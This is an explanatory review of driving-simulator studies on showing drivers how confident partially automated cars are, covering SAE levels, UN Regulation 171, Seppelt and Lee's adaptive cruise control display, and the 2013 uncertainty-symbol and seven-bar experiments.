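# Showing drivers how confident a partially automated car is: evidence from driving simulators

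## The driver's task in partial automation and how confidence can be shown

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must still watch the road and step in when the automation meets something it cannot handle. The driver therefore needs some idea of how far to rely on the car at each moment. One proposal is a confidence display, which is any signal of how likely the automation is, by the software's own estimate, to handle the present situation. Papers also call it an uncertainty or reliability display. It can be a bar on the dashboard, a coloured light, a sound or a vibration in the seat. Researchers have tested such displays in driving simulators, where automation can fail without anyone getting hurt. The experiments differ in how much of the driving the car took over.

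### What Levels 2 and 3 ask of the driver

The usual scale for driving automation, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering standards body SAE International, has six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1, the car controls either speed or steering. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a set speed and slows down behind a slower car. At Level 2, partial automation, the car controls both, and the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set limits. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume control immediately.

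The legal text for Level 2 is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which administers vehicle rules that many countries apply. Under the regulation, the driver does whatever driving the system does not, supervises both the system and the surroundings, and stays responsible throughout.

On paper, Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who watches the road. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, called that distinction "both highly technical and highly tenuous". A Level 3 driver who has not been watching may not know what to do when a takeover request comes. Knowing that a car is Level 2 does not help its driver much either, because the driver still doesn't know whether it can change lanes or get through a roundabout. They give the example of a motorway curve that a car can take one day behind a slower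 vehicle but cannot hold on another day, when nothing ahead slows it down. Having seen the car handle the curve, the driver has good reason to expect it to do so again.

### Why watching is hard

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 paper on automation Carsten and Martens quote, wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic audible alarm has to do the monitoring. She also noted the irony that designers install automation because it outperforms the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

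Complacency, by contrast, comes from the driver's experience that the system works, and it can set in well before half an hour has passed. Carsten and Martens write that the more reliable a system seems, the less attention the driver gives it and the more a failure matters. They distinguish the control loop, in which the driver steers and brakes, from the monitoring loop, in which the driver checks how the drive is going. Level 2 automation takes the driver out of the control loop but relies on the driver staying in the monitoring loop. Carsten and Martens doubt that this will happen, since a driver who doesn't have to steer will see little reason to look.

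The figures in their review support this doubt, with some caveats. In a 2012 simulator experiment by Carsten and colleagues, drivers could take up a secondary task (anything besides driving or supervising) whenever they liked. When hands-off lane keeping and adaptive cruise control were both on, drivers who had already experienced the combination chose to watch a video for 43% of their time on the motorway. Level 2 cars have both functions, but Level 2 rules don't let drivers take up secondary tasks so freely. Other studies in the review found that drivers did up to three times as many secondary tasks with adaptive cruise control, and spent 30 to 70% less time looking at the road in highly automated driving. On a test track, some drivers fell asleep even though the experimenters had warned them that the system might fail.

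*New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Carsten and Martens expect the relation to be somewhat different under automation. A long glance at a phone does no harm while the system can handle the situation, but is very dangerous in the seconds when it no longer can. Carsten and Martens were sceptical that drivers could in practice match their attention to the system's reliability at each moment, although this is possible in theory. This was partly because nobody knows that reliability continuously and accurately, and partly because a car that allowed a secondary task for a few seconds, required eyes on the road for ten and then allowed the task again would be exhausting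 to use.

### Informing the driver or warning the driver

Confidence displays are an attempt at that matching. A continuous display stays on throughout the drive and changes with the automation's state, in fine steps or a few stages. The driver is meant to see a confidence bar fall as the lane markings fade, look up, perhaps put a hand on the wheel, and be ready to take over before the car stops steering.

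The alternative is a discrete warning, which comes only when the automation reaches a limit or fails. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Human Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* describes the usual form, in which the car alerts the driver when it detects inattention or road conditions that the automation cannot handle. Between warnings the driver has nothing to read, so their eyes can stay on the road, and a sound will reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. Bainbridge's argument favours this design.

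A driver who has been out of the loop needs an earlier warning than one who has been watching with both hands on the wheel, but Carsten and Martens judged that the Level 2 systems of 2018 failed too unpredictably for timely warnings. This partly supports informing the driver continuously, but a continuous display, like a warning, depends on the automation's assessment of itself. Carsten and Martens observed that cars often indicated that they detected the lane markings and drove out of the lane anyway. For that reason, they questioned whether a proposed "health bar" of technical reliability would be of much use. Neither a confidence display nor a takeover request can alert the driver to a silent failure, which the automation does not detect. A continuous display could even do harm by reassuring the driver with a full bar during such a failure.

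The case for a continuous display assumes that the automation's own confidence estimate will reflect enough of its limits, early enough to be useful, and that the driver will notice the change.

A more detailed display does not necessarily help. Carsten and Martens discussed a Tesla display that showed the surrounding vehicles and lane markings the car detected. Drivers could see what the car had detected, but had to compare the display with the road to find what it had missed. Because studying the display also takes drivers' eyes off the road for longer, they thought it was better at building trust than at keeping a Level 2 driver ready, and better suited to Levels 3 and 4.

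### From the display to the takeover

Most of this research builds on the model of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the model, information from a display shapes a person's beliefs about the automation. These beliefs influence trust, trust influences whether the person intends to rely on the automation, and that intention leads to behaviour. The display then shows the person what the automation does, and the cycle repeats.

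Trust calibration is how closely a driver's trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and it leads to misuse, such as sleeping at the wheel of a Level 2 car. Distrust is trust that falls short of that capability, and it leads to disuse, where the driver leaves a working system switched off. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a lane-keeping system holds 99 of 100 bends in dry weather but 80 of 100 in heavy rain, a driver who trusts it equally in both may be about right on average, but has poor resolution and will overtrust it in the rain. An owner's manual can correct the average level of trust, but a confidence display could also improve resolution because it changes during the drive.

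In driving, the assumption is that when the display shows lower confidence, the driver temporarily trusts the automation less. As a result, the driver would look at the road more and at the secondary task less, understand better what the traffic is doing, and take over sooner or more smoothly if the automation disengages.

Trust is only one influence on reliance; Lee and See also name workload, the operator's self-confidence and lack of time. What drivers report can also differ from what they do. Carsten and Martens describe a 2016 simulator study by Miller and colleagues in which many drivers intervened although they had said on a questionnaire that the car could handle the situation, while others did nothing although they had said it could not. Good calibration does not guarantee safety either, because a driver can have perfectly calibrated, very low trust in a very bad system. Carsten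 and Martens suggest that a driver who trusts a system too little may be safer, because that driver keeps watching.

A visual display can also draw the driver's eyes away from the road, because reading it takes a glance. Carsten and Martens discuss a steering-wheel icon that turned from green to grey when the system stopped working properly. They argue that a driver would notice the change only by chance, or by constantly checking the icon and so not looking outside. A glance at a confidence bar matters little at Level 3 when it only interrupts a video the driver is watching, but at Level 2 it interrupts the supervision that the display is there to support. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's forward view, shortens the time spent looking away from the road. Sound and vibration need no glance, though they can hardly run all the time without becoming a nuisance.

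### How experiments measure the effect

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or from the failure itself if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. Experimenters set their own thresholds for what counts as deliberate, so absolute takeover times are hard to compare across studies. A short takeover time is not always good, since a driver can grab the wheel quickly and swerve.

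Two further measures describe how much room the driver had. Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. Time to collision is the same distance divided by the closing speed, that is, the difference between the two speeds. Take a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 45 metres behind a truck at 20 metres per second (72 km/h):

- time headway = 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 seconds
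- time to collision = 45 ÷ (30 − 20) = 4.5 seconds

If both vehicles drove at 30 metres per second, the headway would still be 1.5 seconds, but the time to collision would be undefined because the gap would not be closing. Headway therefore describes how closely the driver follows, while time to collision describes how urgent the situation has become.

In this example, the automation fails to slow down for the truck, and the driver takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 20 metres during the reaction, to 25 metres, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds when braking starts and rises from there. That lowest value is the minimum time to collision, the usual measure of how close the vehicles came to colliding. If the driver took one second longer to react, braking would start with 15 metres left and a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

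The monitoring ratio is the share of time that the driver spends looking at areas relevant to driving, usually measured with an eye tracker. Each study defines which areas count, and this choice can decide the result for a confidence display, because a glance at the display raises the ratio if the dashboard counts and lowers it otherwise. The ratio also doesn't show whether drivers notice what they look at. To test what drivers have understood, experimenters can freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask where the other vehicles were, what they were doing and what would happen next. This identifies drivers who watched the road while thinking about something else, but it interrupts the drive.

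A secondary-task score measures what the driver achieved in the other task, such as the number of correct quiz answers. A high score may mean that the display let the driver make good use of safe stretches or that the driver neglected the road, and only the takeover measures can show which. On workload questionnaires, drivers rate how demanding the drive was. The best known, the NASA Task Load Index, has six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Trust questionnaires work in much the same way and have the weakness that Miller and colleagues found.

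### What cars show and what the rules require

The production cars that Carsten and Martens surveyed in 2018 showed what they detected rather than how confident they were. Most used a coloured steering-wheel icon to show that automated steering was active. Tesla and BMW also drew the lane lines in colour when the car detected them properly and in grey or white when it did not. When automation disengaged, some systems changed an icon but made no sound.

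UN Regulation No 171 now sets a minimum for the information that cars approved under it must give the driver. Its original text, in force since 22 September 2024, requires the car to show whether the system is active or on standby and to report any detected failure. The car must also inform the driver when the system reaches a limit and, with appropriate lead time, when it detects one ahead. For passenger cars and light vans, the manufacturer can meet the rule on following distance by showing the headway setting permanently or by telling the driver, at first activation, that it is below 2 seconds. The 1.5 seconds in the example above would require that notice. These provisions do not require a graded signal of confidence. If the system cannot detect one of its own limits, and so may fail silently, the manufacturer must document the gap and justify to the approval authority why it does not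 affect safe operation.

The regulation is much more exact about the driver's eyes. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away for 5 seconds must get a request to look back, and a stronger one with sound or vibration at most 3 seconds later. An alert to take control must follow within another 5 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin stopping no later than 18 seconds after the driver looked away. UNECE does not count the dashboard and instrument panel as relevant to driving for this purpose, so looking at a confidence bar there for 5 seconds would trigger the first request. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must get a request after 5 seconds, or up to 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Several of the 2018 cars would not meet this limit. Carsten and Martens timed the first warning at about 30 seconds in a Mercedes E-Class and about 3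 minutes in a Tesla Model S.

A first series of amendments to these rules became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). A second was adopted in June 2026, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Adopted amendments take effect after six months unless enough countries object (European Commission, 2025), so the second series cannot become binding before December 2026. This second series would permit hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Further changes to the original text go to a vote in November 2026, including amendments to how a car assesses the driver's visual disengagement (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026).

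The second series passed despite some dissent. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records a reservation from Norway, whose delegate thought the new permissions might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds uses and does not repair safety defects. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky "Level 2++" technology* (2026), ETSC objected to the main safeguard, the check that the driver is looking ahead, arguing that current eye tracking cannot detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it. The regulation's introduction includes the same caveat about driver monitoring.

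## Adaptive cruise control: a continuous display of its limits against no display and against warnings

Researchers at the University of Iowa tested a continuous display for adaptive cruise control (ACC), the Level 1 system that controls speed while the driver steers. ACC has two limits that are easy to reproduce in a simulator. It brakes only gently, so it cannot keep its distance when the car ahead brakes hard, and its radar can lose the car ahead in heavy rain. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, cite earlier evidence that drivers misjudge what ACC can do. In a 1995 study, drivers approaching a stationary queue did not intervene because they believed ACC would handle it. In a 1997 study, an unexpected acceleration by the ACC ended in a collision a third of the time.

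### What drivers did without a display

The group's first experiment had no display. Seppelt, Lees and Lee (2005), in *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, had 16 drivers complete two 18-minute drives, one under manual control and one with ACC available. The simulated ACC kept a time headway of 1.5 seconds and braked at no more than 0.28 g (about 2.7 metres per second squared), a third of the car's braking power. In the traffic periods, the car ahead braked too hard for ACC to match. In the rain periods, the radar intermittently lost track of the car ahead.

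In traffic, drivers with ACC engaged took an average of 3.2 seconds to brake after the car ahead began to slow, compared with 2.1 seconds in the manual drive. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Drivers using ACC still had no collisions, compared with eight in the manual drives, because the ACC began braking before they reacted. Seppelt and colleagues found no such safety benefit in rain, where a radar dropout also stopped the ACC from braking.

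Drivers were also slow to adjust how much they relied on the system. At the same level of performance, they used ACC more when it was getting worse than when it was recovering. A driver who can judge the ACC only by its mistakes will always adjust late, and a continuous display might shorten the delay.

### A shape that moves with the gap

Seppelt and Lee designed their display using ecological interface design, a method engineers had developed for complex systems such as process control plants. The designer first works out which constraints in the environment govern the task, both in normal operation and when something unexpected happens. The display then shows those constraints in a form that people can perceive directly, without calculating anything. For following another car, Seppelt and Lee identified three quantities: time headway, time to collision, and relative speed (the driver's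 speed minus the speed of the car ahead).

Each quantity controlled one feature of a yellow shape on a 7-inch dashboard screen:

- Time headway set the vertical position. The shape sank as headway shortened, and left the top of the screen when headway exceeded 7 seconds.
- Inverse time to collision, which is 1 divided by time to collision, set the height. The shape grew taller as a collision came nearer and would have filled the height of the screen at impact. Above 20 seconds to collision, it stayed at a fixed minimum height.
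- Relative speed set the width. The faster the driver was closing on the car ahead, the wider the shape.

The inverse is useful because time to collision itself becomes infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, whereas its inverse simply falls to zero. Take again the car that travels at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind a truck at 20 metres per second. If nobody brakes for 2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 25 metres and the display changes as follows:

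| Feature of the shape | Quantity | At 45 metres | At 25 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | Time headway | 1.5 s | 0.83 s |
| Height | Inverse time to collision | 0.22 per second | 0.40 per second |
| Width | Relative speed | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |

The shape sinks and grows taller but keeps its width. If the truck also braked, the shape would widen too, and the driver would see it loom.

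When the driver was closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape was a triangle pointing down, like a yield sign. When the car ahead was pulling away, the shape became a trapezoid, which the designers meant to look harmless. A driver could therefore tell the two situations apart without reading any of the three quantities.

Dashed lines showed the limits of the ACC. One line near the bottom of the screen marked a headway of about 1.5 seconds. Two more formed an open triangle, and when the shape grew past them in height or width, the ACC had reached its 0.28 g braking limit. The lines stayed still while the shape moved, so a driver could see how much braking the ACC had left and how fast it was using it up.

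As the rain grew heavier, the shape on the display faded from bright yellow to light yellow and then to light grey, to signal that the radar data had become less reliable. When the radar lost the car ahead, the shape froze, then jumped to its correct position once the radar recovered.

The fading colour is a confidence display in the ordinary sense, because it showed the driver how far to trust the sensor. The shape is a less clear case. It showed how close the ACC was to a known physical limit by showing what the car ahead was doing, so a driver who braked because the triangle grew may have been responding to the traffic without thinking about the ACC.

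### The 2006 experiment

Seppelt and Lee randomly assigned 24 drivers aged 25 to 40 to drive with the display or without it. Each person completed four 20-minute drives in a fixed-base simulator, one in traffic and one in rain under manual control, then one of each with ACC available. In the ACC drives, they chose when to switch it on. The experimenters told them its maximum braking power and advised them to use it only when conditions allowed safe driving at a steady speed. They told drivers with the display that the shape conveyed speed and distance, but did not explain what the reference lines meant.

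An ACC drive contained up to 44 failures, which occurred only while the ACC was on. Their severity rose and fell with the traffic or the rain, from failures that a driver could barely perceive (level 1) to clearly threatening ones (level 4). If the driver did nothing, they left the following margins:

| Level | Failures per drive | Headway | Duration in traffic | Time to collision in traffic | Duration in rain | Time to collision in rain |
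|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 8.5 s | 0.5 s | 20 s |
| 2 | 16 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s | 9 s | 1.8 s | 14 s |
| 3 | 8 | 1.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.5 s | 3.35 s | 10 s |
| 4 | 4 | 0.9 s | 5.0 s | 3.5 s | 5.27 s | 4.5 s |

In the worst traffic failures, the car ahead braked at 0.75 g for one second and lost about 7.4 metres per second. The ACC, braking at 0.28 g, took about 2.7 seconds to lose as much speed, while the gap kept closing. In the rain failures, the car ahead did nothing unusual, but the ACC stopped detecting it and sped up towards the set speed of 55 miles per hour (89 km/h).

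### Traffic: earlier braking and no collisions

Drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures became more severe. Those with it braked sooner and took about the same time at every level of severity. They also had more headway left when they braked, and their reaction times and headways varied less. The drivers without the display had five collisions, and those with it had none.

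The collision result is weaker than its reported significance (p = 0.025) suggests, because the chi-squared test Seppelt and Lee used is unreliable with so few events. If each collision had been equally likely to happen in either group, all five would have fallen in the same group 1 time in 16. Seppelt and Lee also don't report how many drivers the five collisions involved. In the traffic periods of the 2005 experiment, which used the same braking limit, drivers without a display had no collisions while ACC was on, so the number of collisions probably depends heavily on how hard the car ahead brakes.

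The braking times are better evidence, though they cover only the occasions when a driver braked. Few drivers braked at the mild levels, and Seppelt and Lee note that those who did were the cautious ones.

To see how drivers took over and whether they did so in time, Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 interventions, made with the brake pedal or "Off" button, into eight clusters. They classed four clusters as safe, with plenty of time and distance left, and four as unsafe. Adding up the clusters in their table gives 38 safe interventions with the display and 27 without, a difference that was not significant, and 49 unsafe interventions in each group. The display may have led drivers to take over early more often, but drivers with it made as many late takeovers as those without it.

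The clearest difference was in a cluster of 11 early interventions, nearly all in traffic, in which drivers took over about 9 seconds before a possible collision. Nine of the 11 came from drivers with the display. In this cluster and a similar one, drivers with the display often switched the ACC off with the button, while every driver without the display used the brake. Pressing the button is a deliberate decision to stop relying on the system, but a driver may be forced to brake. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the display changed how drivers managed the ACC as well as how fast they reacted. However, it rests on only 22 interventions across the two clusters, picked out of an analysis in which the display had no significant effect on strategy overall.

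Seppelt and Lee report that drivers with the display braked in response to the traffic failures more often than drivers without it at every level of severity, a highly significant difference. Yet their table of interventions, which combines rain and traffic, lists 51 takeovers by brake with the display and 52 without. They do not explain this apparent discrepancy.

The display also did not change how much drivers used the ACC between failures, which was a little over two thirds of the time. Reliance lagged behind performance, as it had in 2005. Drivers in both groups used the ACC more while it was deteriorating than while it was recovering, so the display did not remove this lag.

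### Rain: no measurable benefit

In rain, the display had no significant effect on how fast drivers braked or how much headway they had left. This was a weak test because drivers tended to switch the ACC off when it rained, so they met few failures. The two groups together braked only 46 times in response to failures.

The table of interventions suggests that the display made so little difference because drivers could tell from the rain, without the fading triangle, that the radar might have trouble. They could see the rain on the simulator's screen and hear it through the speakers. Two of the safe clusters consist mostly of drivers who switched the ACC off in the rain with time to spare, and these clusters contain 22 interventions with the display and 21 without it.

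Seppelt and Lee also blame the design. The shape froze when the radar failed and faded to signal lower reliability. By the time freezing was most frequent, the shape was such a pale grey that a driver could hardly see whether it was moving. Seppelt and Lee suggested lowering the resolution of the image instead, so that the shape would become coarser as the data became more uncertain.

This null result rests on few data points, but it matters for later displays because the fading colour was the only part of the display that conveyed uncertainty about the automation's own sensing, as a confidence bar does. The benefit in traffic came from the part that showed a measured gap against a fixed limit.

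### What the secondary task could and could not show

During every drive, participants listened to messages that described three restaurants by price, quality and waiting time, and then answered questions about them aloud. Seppelt and Lee used the speed of the answers to measure how much attention drivers had to spare. In rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds without it. In traffic, the times were 3.2 and 4.5 seconds, a difference just short of statistical significance. Accuracy was about 71% in both conditions and did not depend on the display.

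Opponents of continuous displays had predicted the opposite. They favor discrete warnings alone, an approach known as display-by-exception, because they think anything more distracts the driver. The faster answers count against the claim that a continuous display must overload people. But they don't show that the display leaves drivers free to look elsewhere, because the task was entirely spoken. A driver could look at the triangle while listening to a restaurant review, but not while reading a text message. The screen sat about 8 degrees to the side of the driver's line of sight and 11 degrees below it, and Seppelt and Lee report no measurements of where drivers looked.

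The gain may also have had little to do with automation. The display stayed on during the manual drives, and its effect on answering speed did not differ significantly between manual driving and ACC. In manual driving, drivers with the display also kept a more consistent headway when they braked. Both results would make sense if the display worked mainly as a distance gauge, which helps anyone following another car.

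The instructions strengthen this reading. The experimenters told every driver to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and paid a bonus of up to 5 dollars for doing so precisely. Seppelt and Lee acknowledge that this may have made drivers quicker to notice failures, but think it unlikely to have favoured the display, since both groups had the same instructions. But only one group had a screen with a line at about 1.5 seconds. Even without an explanation of the line, those drivers could have learned its meaning by watching where the shape settled when the ACC was working.

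The simulated ACC failed 44 times in 20 minutes, which no real ACC does, and this could bias the result in either direction. Seppelt and Lee argue that they may have underestimated the display's benefit, because people neglect automation that rarely fails and would then need a display more. But people may neglect the display for the same reason. After three months of seeing nothing of interest on it, a driver may no longer look at it when the triangle begins to grow.

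### Was informing better than warning?

Seppelt and Lee concluded that "informing drivers may be more effective than warning drivers." Their experiment could not test this, because neither group received warnings. They justified comparing their display with no display by saying that the icons in production cars mostly showed fixed settings, such as the chosen speed, which would not have changed during the drive. That is a fair reason for leaving out the icons, but an alarm that sounds when the ACC reaches its braking limit would be a much harder test of the display than an icon.

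In *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies*, a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2008) examined how driver performance changes with adaptive cruise control and with the sense an alert addresses.

*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) reports two simulator experiments with 48 drivers, again using ACC. The first directly compared discrete warnings with continuous information about the state of the ACC relative to its limits. Drivers with continuous information relied on the ACC more appropriately, responded proactively to failures more often and understood the system better. The second compared visual, auditory and combined displays, and the combined display performed best. Seppelt and Lee recommend that cars tell drivers what the automation is doing in the present situation, rather than only alerting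 them to failures or to the need to take over.

This directly supports the 2006 claim, although part of the advantage follows from the definition of a discrete warning. A warning that comes only when the ACC reaches its limit gives the driver no reason to act before then, so a driver with continuous information will almost inevitably act early more often. Acting early is useful if it leaves a larger margin, but it is a drawback if the driver switches off a system that would have handled the situation. More frequent proactive responses therefore don't show that driving was safer, which has to be judged from collisions and the minimum time to collision.

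Better understanding of the system is harder to explain away, since drivers could in principle learn from warnings too. It also fits the reasoning behind the display. A driver who watches the shape during ordinary braking sees how the ACC behaves well inside its limits, while a driver who hears an alarm learns only where one limit was. Knowing how the ACC behaves inside its limits might help in a situation that the designers had not foreseen.

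A car could use both methods, showing its state throughout the drive and sounding an alarm when it reaches a limit. The practical question is then how much the display adds to the alarm. Later experiments came closer to testing this by comparing a confidence bar with a takeover request alone.

### The cost of looking and the cost of thinking

Seppelt's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), which Lee supervised, set out to weigh the costs and benefits of continuous visual and auditory feedback. It also used a quantitative model to work out how a driver's understanding of ACC contributes to failures between driver and system, and to predict how drivers would respond to feedback. It concluded that continuous feedback is a workable way to calibrate trust and reliance. The display was meant to convey at a glance what the automation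 is for, how it works and how well it is performing.

A display places a visual demand on drivers, which is the time their eyes spend on it, and a cognitive demand, which is the effort of working out what it means. Seppelt and Lee (2019) conclude that both depend mainly on which sense the display addresses and how complex its features are. They endorse continuous feedback only if the design keeps both demands low.

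Sound demands little visual attention, but it is less suited to conveying several quantities at once. The combined display may have done best because drivers could hear that something was changing and then look at the picture to see what it was. The same reasoning led other researchers to try vibration and light.

### What a speed-only system leaves open

A driver using ACC still has to steer, which keeps bringing their eyes back to the road. They are therefore likely to notice a car braking ahead even without a display. At Level 2 the car also steers, so that safeguard is gone or nearly gone. The driver then needs a display more, but may be looking at neither the display nor the road when it changes. The ACC experiments cannot show whether the greater need for a display or the risk of missing it matters more.

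They also involved only one kind of takeover, in which the driver brakes or switches off the ACC because the gap to the car ahead is closing. When a Level 2 system fails in a bend, the driver has to steer at once and perhaps brake as well, and the car can drift out of its lane before any gap has closed.

The shape would be hard to adapt to steering because lane keeping has no single limit. The ACC had a braking limit of 0.28 g that the designers could draw as a line, and the radar measured how near the car was to it. Whether a car can hold its lane depends on the curve, the speed, the state of the markings and, above all, whether the camera has identified the markings correctly. A display for lane keeping would have to show how reliable the sensing is, as the fading colour did in the rain.

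## An uncertainty symbol and a seven-bar scale: two experiments of 2013

Unlike the earlier experiments on adaptive cruise control, two simulator experiments published in 2013 used cars that also steered. Each compared drivers who had a display of the automation's uncertainty with drivers who had none. One display was a symbol that appeared only when the situation was unclear, and the other was a seven-bar scale that stayed on throughout. Both experiments predate the SAE levels. Their automation was closest to Level 3 (conditional automation), because drivers could do other things but had to step in when the car could not handle the situation.

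### The uncertain face

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed an uncertainty symbol to one group of drivers but not to another. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, describes the symbol as a schematic face with an uncertain expression, which appeared in the instrument cluster in unclear situations. Every driver in the experiment experienced both high and low automation reliability, did secondary tasks during the drive, and had to cooperate with the automation to stay safe.

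When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, which gave them more time to act. Beller and colleagues analysed this partly with quantile regression, which can estimate an effect at any point in a distribution, whereas ordinary regression estimates the effect on the average. The shortest times matter most for safety. Suppose five drivers without a symbol have times to collision of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 seconds, and five drivers with it have 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Both groups average 4 seconds, but the shortest time is twice as long with the symbol.

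In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) report the opposite, that the minimum time to collision was significantly lower with the symbol, which would mean drivers came closer to a collision. This looks like an error, since they cite the result as evidence of better safety, and Kunze described the effect on time to collision as positive in a thesis a year later.

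Drivers with the symbol also had better situation awareness, meaning that they understood better what was happening around the car, and they were more aware that the automation could fail. The second gain is not very surprising, because a driver who keeps seeing a doubtful face on the dashboard can learn that the car has limits without experiencing a failure.

The symbol may have worked by directing drivers' attention to the road. Kunze and colleagues inferred from performance on the secondary task that drivers with the symbol gave more attention to the road in critical situations. This evidence is indirect, because a driver who stops working on the task may be looking at the road or at the face on the dashboard. The longer time to collision makes it more likely that drivers were looking at the road.

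Since the other group had no symbol at all, an ordinary alarm at the same moment might have worked just as well. Heesen and Baumann (2013), in *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, compared uncertainty information with conventional alarm strategies in another simulator study, with 50 drivers in separate groups. The drivers did not have to monitor the automated car constantly. Those who received the uncertainty information better understood how the system worked and adjusted their trust. Heesen and Baumann also set out to measure behaviour, but the advantages they report concern understanding and trust. It is therefore unclear whether the symbol would still lead to a longer time to collision when compared with an alarm.

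### Seven bars in the snow

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group had a seven-bar scale in the instrument cluster that showed how able the car was to keep driving. The other group had no scale.

Drivers with the scale took over faster when they had to than drivers without it. They also spent more time looking away from the road and, as Kunze notes, kept up other tasks for longer. They trusted the automation less. Helldin and colleagues concluded that the scale let drivers do more besides driving without making the drive less safe.

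The takeover times support only part of that conclusion. A driver who has watched the bars fall may already have put the tablet away and taken hold of the wheel, so a short takeover time partly reflects preparation. The scale is meant to prompt that preparation, but a driver who takes over quickly may still handle the car clumsily.

### Looking away longer and taking over faster

The drivers who watched the road less were faster. This could happen if the scale affected both when and how much drivers looked at the road.

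Suppose that one minute of a ten-minute drive brings heavy snow. A driver without a scale cannot tell how well the car is driving and watches the road 60% of the time throughout. A driver with the scale watches 50% of the time during the nine easy minutes and all of the time during the snow, or 55% overall. The second driver's attention would be more efficient. They watch less overall, but they are certain to be watching if the car fails in the snow, while the first driver has only a 60% chance of watching then.

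It becomes risky when the car fails while the scale is high. In an easy minute, the driver with the scale has a 50% chance of watching and the driver without it still has 60%. Which driver is better off overall depends on the share of failures that happen while the scale is low. Call that share *p*. The driver with the scale is more likely to be watching when a failure occurs if

*p* > (*w* − *h*) ÷ (*l* − *h*)

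where *w* is the share of time the driver without a scale watches the road, and *h* and *l* are the shares for the driver with the scale when it is high and when it is low. With the figures above, *p* must exceed (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20%. If the driver relaxed further and watched only 30% of the time while the scale was high, *p* would have to exceed 43%. The more a driver relies on the scale, the better it has to be at anticipating failures.

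Helldin's experiment was a favourable test in this respect, because the snow caused the car's difficulty and the scale tracked it. In an unfavourable test, the car would fail without warning while the scale showed all seven bars.

Total time looking away also doesn't show whether drivers used their attention efficiently. Two drivers can both look away for half a minute, one in twenty short glances and the other in one long glance, and only the second is likely to miss a whole change in the traffic. To show that attention was efficient, researchers would have to report glances separately for each level of the scale and include some failures that the scale gave no warning of.

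At Level 2, looking away from the road for longer would be a drawback of the display, even if drivers took over faster. Helldin's drivers gained time for other tasks, but this is a benefit only where drivers are allowed to do them.

### Trust rose in one experiment and fell in the other

Drivers who saw the uncertain face reported more trust in the automation and accepted it more readily than drivers who did not, while drivers who saw the seven bars trusted it less. Both teams saw their result as support for the display. Beller and colleagues argued that showing uncertainty may make people more willing to accept a fallible system, and Helldin and colleagues took the lower trust as a sign that drivers' trust was better calibrated.

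Either a rise or a fall in average trust could be right. A symbol that appears before trouble can make the rest of the drive feel safer, and a scale that drops in snow can correct a driver who thought the car could handle any weather. But neither change shows better calibration without a measure of how much trust the car deserved, and a questionnaire score is hard to compare with a failure rate. A better test would be whether a driver's trust rises and falls with the automation's capability during the drive, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. Kunze named this as a gap in the earlier work, and it became one of the questions for the heartbeat display that built on both experiments.

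Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, covers several kinds of automation and draws a more cautious conclusion than the driving result alone suggests. It found that showing operators how a system reasons and performs can improve their performance and trust calibration, but may also increase their workload and slow their decisions.

### A symbol that appears and a scale that stays

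The uncertain face is either present or absent. It works like an early warning, because its appearance alerts the driver to a change. It means that the car may not cope, but unlike a takeover request, it leaves the driver to decide what to do. The seven bars are a fully continuous display.

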